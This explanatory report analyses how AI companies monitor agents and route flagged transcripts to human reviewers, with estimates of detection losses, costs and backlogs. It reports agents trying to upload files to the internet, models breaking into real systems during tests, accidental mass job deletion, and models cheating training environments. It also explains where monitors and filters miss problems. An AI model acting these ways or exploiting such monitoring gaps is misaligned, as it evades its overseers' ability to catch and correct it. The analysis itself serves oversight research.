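*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why it is risky for a company to measure its judge's error rates once and use the same correction for every agent. It cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% on the longest. A correction based on short transcripts would therefore be wrong for an agent that works for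 hours.

In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' attempts at tasks into 48 kinds by length, subject and use of tools. They corrected the judge separately for each kind, using 600 human labels from earlier work, but the estimated success rate still had an average error of 18.8 percentage points, equivalent to reporting 79% when the truth is 60%. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 7.7 points. When people instead labelled a random 12% of the attempts under study, the error fell to between 1.8 and 2.0 points. A random sample works better because it covers the same mix of attempts that the company wants to measure.

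The 12% shouldn't become a target, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels, and Ameur and colleagues don't report how many attempts the 12% came from. The data were also partly artificial, and the simulation treats human labels as correct. Real reviewers' mistakes would carry over into the corrected rate. If reviewers recognise only 54% of bad transcripts and never mark a good one as bad, the corrected rate will be about half the true rate, however good the judge is.

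Managers who check the results every day and stop when they like them create a different error. Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals after every attempt, up to 3,000 attempts. The intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. Treating related tasks as independent can also produce false differences between agents. In the paper's simulation of eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects, this happened 19% of the time. Accounting for tasks from the same project cut that to 3.5%.

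*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for checking results repeatedly with fewer human labels. To estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines with an interval ten percentage points wide, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best existing method. An ordinary random sample analyzed only once, without an AI judge, would need about 380. A company that can fix its sample size in advance and wait for the result will therefore save its reviewers a lot of work.

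Guarantees for repeated looks also hold only if the agent stays the same. If a company changes its model every month, last month's clean transcripts are weak evidence about the new model, and sampling has to start over. Sampling enough for a limit of 0.1% takes 1,500 hours a month at half an hour per transcript, which is the work of ten full-time reviewers.

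## How companies choose what people review

People at the leading AI companies mostly do targeted review. An AI monitor reads nearly all the agents' activity, other AI systems filter and summarise what it flags, and people review what remains. This lets a few reviewers concentrate on the most suspicious transcripts, but it doesn't show them any that the monitor fails to flag or the filters remove.

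### From all activity to fifty transcripts

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. In five months it produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of transcripts, or roughly 46 a week. Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of transcripts went to people for review.

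The monitoring uncovered agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported on their own, though this is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice. Out of 10 to 100 million transcripts, the unmonitored 0.1% would be 10,000 to 100,000, at least ten times the number that people reviewed.

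Anthropic checks its agents' work twice. One of these checks is a monitor that screens each action before it takes effect. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. Out of a billion decisions that month, that is about 21,000 blocked actions. Seven full-time reviewers could check them all at three minutes each.

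Other monitors read transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic described in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor read everything the agents wrote in the most common agent tools, including their reasoning. Another also read what the agents were responding to, but only for a quarter of the steps in which they took an action. If the sampling is random, a session with 20 actions has a 99.7% chance of being sampled at least once, compared with 58% for a session with three.

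Anthropic considered this enough to cover most of the activity because most transcripts contain many actions. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, based on the August figures, that transcripts average two to five decisions each. This discrepancy is another reason to suspect that the inferred total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week is too high.

Each of these monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. Another AI filter discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read both sides of the exchange. An AI tool summarised what was left and picked out the most concerning actions for researchers, who reviewed about 50 transcripts a week. In August, people were still reviewing about 50 a week, out of 100,000 that the monitor flagged.

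| Stage at Anthropic, August 2026 | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts (inferred) | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Left after filtering, if the filter still discards 95% | 5,000 | 0.005–0.01% |
| Reviewed by people | 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The share of transcripts that people review is at least 10,000 times smaller than a 1% audit rate. If the inferred total number of transcripts is ten times too high, people review up to 0.001% of them, which is still 1,000 times smaller than 1%. People review one in 2,000 flags, and that share doesn't depend on the inferred total.

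Researchers decide what to examine partly from AI-written summaries, which could influence their judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The trial concerned research decisions, not safety reviews, so the figure doesn't apply directly here. But a summary that makes an action sound routine could easily stop a busy reviewer from opening the transcript.

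### What fifty reviews cost

At 90 minutes each, 50 reviews a week take 75 hours, the work of about two full-time reviewers. At $50 to $200 an hour, that costs between $195,000 and $780,000 a year. The 90 minutes is an assumption based on the experiment in which auditors given that long did little better than chance at spotting sabotaged research. If half an hour is enough, one person could do all 50 reviews and have time left over.

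The next table shows how many full-time reviewers Anthropic would need to have people review more of what the monitor flags.

| What people review each week | 4 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 transcripts | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| The 5,000 left after filtering | 10 | 72 | 217 |
| All 100,000 flagged | 190 | 1,400 | 4,300 |

At half an hour per transcript, 72 reviewers, or about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, could read everything that gets through the filter. Whether this would be worth the money depends on how many of the other 4,950 transcripts contain something serious. The company could roughly estimate that number by having people read a random hundred of them, which would take 50 hours.

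Reviewing OpenAI's 46 alerts a week would take 69 hours at 90 minutes each, but that alert count dates from March or earlier. Agent runtime per person at OpenAI rose elevenfold between May and the autumn. If alerts rose by the same factor, there would be about 500 a week, and reviewing them would take 22 people.

### Human checking that these figures leave out

These rates count only dedicated safety review. People also check a lot of the agents' work as part of their regular jobs. According to Anthropic, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which include most of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some research code. One code review can cover the result of hundreds of actions. People have therefore reviewed far more than 0.0001% of the agents' finished code, though they don't usually see how the agents produced it.

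The growing amount of code is straining this kind of review. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Reviewing all of it as closely as before would take each engineer eight times as long. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck.

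Users also supervise their own agents. In the Claude Code study covered by The Decoder, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. An interruption is good evidence that the user was paying attention, but most users are probably watching for mistakes that would spoil their task, and an agent may copy a password without spoiling it.

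### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful transcripts are rare, so even an accurate monitor flags mostly harmless ones. If p is the share of items that are bad, m the share of bad items that the monitor flags and f the share of good items that it flags by mistake, then:

**share of flags that are real = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × f)**

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports error rates for a real system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 94% of high-priority harmful conversations and had a false-positive rate of 1%. Applied to a million conversations, those rates give the following results.

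| Bad conversations | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 9,900 | 49% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 940 | 9,990 | 8.6% | 60 |
| 100 | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |

If 100 conversations in a million are bad, a reviewer reading at random would read an average of 10,000 to find each bad one. A reviewer reading only the conversations a monitor flagged would read an average of 107. At four minutes per conversation, that is about seven hours of work instead of 667. The monitor is therefore very useful, even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

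The true number of missed conversations could be higher. Anthropic measured the 94% against conversations that a more expensive AI classifier had flagged, so the figure excludes any harm that both systems missed. The rates also come from ordinary users' conversations and may not apply to agents.

Reducing false alarms saves reviewers more time than catching the last few bad cases. In the example with 100 bad conversations, catching all of them would add six real flags to about 10,000 others. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 flags, and one in 12 of the remaining flags would be real.

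Business customers are about to face the same problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes a system that sends alerts to the customer's own staff, with nobody at Anthropic reading them. Banks asked for this because they have rules about who may see confidential records. A bank with a million interactions a month and a 1% false-alarm rate would need four or five full-time reviewers to spend four minutes on each alert.

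### What filtering loses

A second filter can remove most of the false alarms, but it also discards some real ones. If it discards 95% of the 10,093 flags in the example while keeping 80% of the real ones, about 505 flags remain, and 75 of them are real. Reviewers then find about one bad conversation in every seven they read, but the system as a whole misses 25 out of 100 bad conversations instead of six.

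These assumptions roughly match a small test from Anthropic's April update. Staff inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and the second stage flagged four of them for researchers. With only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems the new versions would discard.

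The filter also has to rank problems by importance. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass either on to researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous behaviour. This was a reasonable priority, but the people running those jobs might have considered the deletions more important.

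*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured what selective checking loses, using records of agents doing office tasks, some of which had ended in harm. In one arrangement, an AI auditor examined every action before it took effect. In the other, simple rules picked out risky-looking actions, and the auditor examined only those. The model used as the auditor had also improved the rules and its own instructions over five rounds by studying earlier mistakes.

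| | Auditor checks every action | Auditor checks selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |

Selective checking cut the number of audits by 71% but missed seven more unsafe runs overall than full auditing. In ten cases, only the full audit found the problem. In five of these, the rules skipped the crucial action. Two of the skipped actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by number without the button's text, so the rules could not screen for what the agent had clicked. In the other five cases, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently to flag the run.

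More than half of the test runs were unsafe, which is far more than a company should expect. If only 1,000 runs in a million were unsafe, a full audit, which checks every action, would detect 815 of them and produce about 118,000 false alarms. A selective audit would detect 728 and produce about 59,000 false alarms. If people had time to review 1,000 of the flags, chosen at random, they would find about seven unsafe runs with the full audit and about 12 with the selective one. The selective audit detects fewer unsafe runs, but reviewers find more of them because they spend less time on false alarms.

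That advantage depends on a false-alarm rate calculated from only four wrongly flagged runs. On a separate set of runs, the same selective audit wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe ones. The rules also needed the five rounds of improvement. Before those, the selective audit detected only 37% of unsafe test runs and avoided less than a fifth of the audits.

### Work that the monitor doesn't flag

Targeted review can't show what the monitor missed. If agents faked test results in 10,000 transcripts and the monitor couldn't recognise faked results, reviewers could read 50 flagged transcripts and find nothing wrong. Reading another 50 flagged transcripts wouldn't help.

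Something similar happened with Anthropic's evaluations, its tests of what models can do. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside organisation's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

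Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that this undermines the company's assurance that it would notice serious misbehavior by its models.

People reading a small random sample would probably have missed the break-ins, but they might have noticed the internet connection, which was presumably open in every run that used the same faulty setup. Random samples are good for finding common conditions like this, which can point to rarer and more serious problems.

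Adding a random sample to targeted review takes fairly little staff time. Reading 60 random transcripts a week at half an hour each takes 30 hours, slightly less than a full-time reviewer's week. That adds up to 3,120 transcripts a year. If the reviewer found no bad ones and missed nothing, the true rate of bad transcripts over that period would be below about 0.1%.

Reviewers should check a separate sample of the flags that the filter discards, because bad transcripts are probably more common among them than in the general traffic. If the filter discards 95,000 flags a week and reviewers find two bad transcripts in a random 100, the best estimate is that it discards 1,900 bad ones a week. That estimate would be very imprecise, but still a strong reason to change the filter.

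Anthropic's April update says that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the AI systems that score its models' behaviour in training and tests. They selected a substantial minority of the transcripts by random draws, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on the AI scores, and didn't find many important misses. Suppose they spent 50 hours reading 100 transcripts, 30 of them chosen at random. If they found no misses in those 30, that would show only that the scoring missed something in fewer than about 10% of cases.

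### Testing the reviewers

A flag is useful only if the reviewer judges it correctly. When Anthropic reviewed its models' training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, monitors flagged environments where a model could get a high score by cheating, and a person then decided whether each flag was correct. Anthropic says reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

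By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms reasonably expect the next flag to be false too, so stricter criteria may help less than a more accurate monitor.

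Companies could measure such mistakes directly by planting known flaws. U.S. medical laboratories, like airport screeners, are already tested this way. Pistillo and colleagues explain that laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. They propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into a system, that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

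The result depends on where the testers insert the flaws. If they insert them at the start, they measure the whole system, but the monitor or the filter may discard a flaw before a person sees it. If they insert them among the transcripts that people are about to review, they measure only the reviewers. Adding five flaws a week to a queue of 50 transcripts would give 100 results in 20 weeks. If reviewers caught 54 of the 100 flaws, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

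For a rough idea of how losses add up, suppose monitoring covers 99.9% of activity, the monitor flags 94% of bad transcripts, the filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 54% of what reaches them:

**0.999 × 0.94 × 0.8 × 0.54 = 41%**

These rates come from different systems, and the calculation assumes that people review everything the filter keeps. It also assumes that reviewers catch these flaws as often as ordinary mistakes, though the flaws may be easier or harder to recognise. Testing the whole system would avoid these assumptions. But the example shows why improving the monitor alone has limited value. A monitor that flagged everything would raise the result only from 41% to 43%, while reviewers who caught 90% of the flaws that reached them would raise it to 68%.

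According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review. In its April update, Anthropic also said it hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models or find effective remedies. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

### Delays and backlogs

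Agents can keep working while their flagged actions await review. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to the start of review, and from review to remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, so hiring more people to read alerts would have saved at most three minutes. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. An agent that acts every 16 seconds could take about 560 actions in that time.

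Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That is soon enough to learn how a model behaves, since the evidence will still be available, but too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files.

A sudden increase in flags could lengthen these delays. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 transcripts a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, but only if no other cases arrived in the meantime:

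**weeks to clear = backlog ÷ (reviews per week − new cases per week)**

| Reviews per week | No new cases | 40 new cases per week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 weeks | 500 weeks |
| 100 | 50 weeks | 83 weeks |
| 500 | 10 weeks | 11 weeks |

If 50 new cases arrived each week, a team that could review only 50 would never clear the backlog.

A real company would respond to an emergency by bringing in more people. Ten reviewers spending four minutes on each flag could look at all 5,000 in about a week. If the flags had a common cause, reading a few dozen might reveal it. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up but doubt this would be enough in a severe incident.

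An incident may also produce no visible backlog. Anthropic's monitor already flags 100,000 transcripts a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. At the usual review rate of one in 2,000, people would see two or three of the new flags. A queue of 5,000 would form only if the filter rated them as unusually serious. Review times could therefore look normal during an incident because the filter was discarding the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues recommend publishing the number of flags that AI systems close without a person, which would make this easier to notice.

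Automatic responses can reduce the harm from slow reviews. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for its test environments that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent can do nothing more while the alert awaits review. A false alarm interrupts the task, which is usually a small loss in a test but could be a large one when an agent has been working for days.

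### Whether present review is enough

In August 2025, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that companies can supervise agents with the methods they already use for people. Lee described approving Claude Code's commands one at a time, often without understanding them, and eventually giving it blanket permission for many of them. He concluded that people should limit what an agent can access instead of watching everything it does.

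The principle of least privilege means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. It is easier to apply to agents than to employees, because a company can start a new copy of the agent for each task on its own isolated computer. If the result is bad, the company can delete that copy and try again. Automated tests and an experienced developer can check the agent's code before release, and the company can then release it to 1% of users first. Lee expects programmers to have more time for these reviews once agents do the routine coding.

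If Lee is right, reading 0.0001% of transcripts could be enough, because most of what an agent does inside an isolated computer can't hurt anyone. Lee accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and that some agents will cause harm, but expects companies to learn from these failures, as they have with other technologies.

Pistillo and colleagues believe that human review is already inadequate. People see only what AI systems select for them, and the amount of work pushes them to approve it without much thought or hand the review to more AI. The researchers expect this to get worse as agents start to choose research goals, because reviewers may struggle to tell what an agent is trying to achieve, let alone whether it is doing it properly. Agents that help build their successors could also pass on any of their own faults that reviewers miss.

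Events since August 2025 support parts of both arguments. The July incidents happened because Anthropic relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, which was set up incorrectly. The remedies were mostly the kind Lee recommends, such as checking that environments are isolated and adding barriers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Ordinary techniques were useful, but applying them took far more staff than the two people needed for 50 reviews a week.

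Lee's prediction about code review has held up less well. Programmers may have more time to review, but agents have increased the amount of code even faster. Least privilege is also harder to apply inside an AI company. An agent whose job is to improve the training code needs access to it, and a small change there could affect every later model.

People who review a tiny percentage of activity may still see most of the risk, because a good monitor could put most of the serious cases among the 50 they review. The low percentages therefore aren't enough to show that Pistillo and colleagues are right. The disagreement is largely about how many serious problems get past the whole system and how much damage they could do. Planting known flaws and counting how many get through would help estimate the first.

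The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's safety case in its October 2026 review of the company's August risk report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The report covers only the models Anthropic had at the time, as thezvi points out, so METR's agreement doesn't extend to later ones. The same 50 reviews a week could become inadequate with a more capable model, even if the number of transcripts stayed the same.
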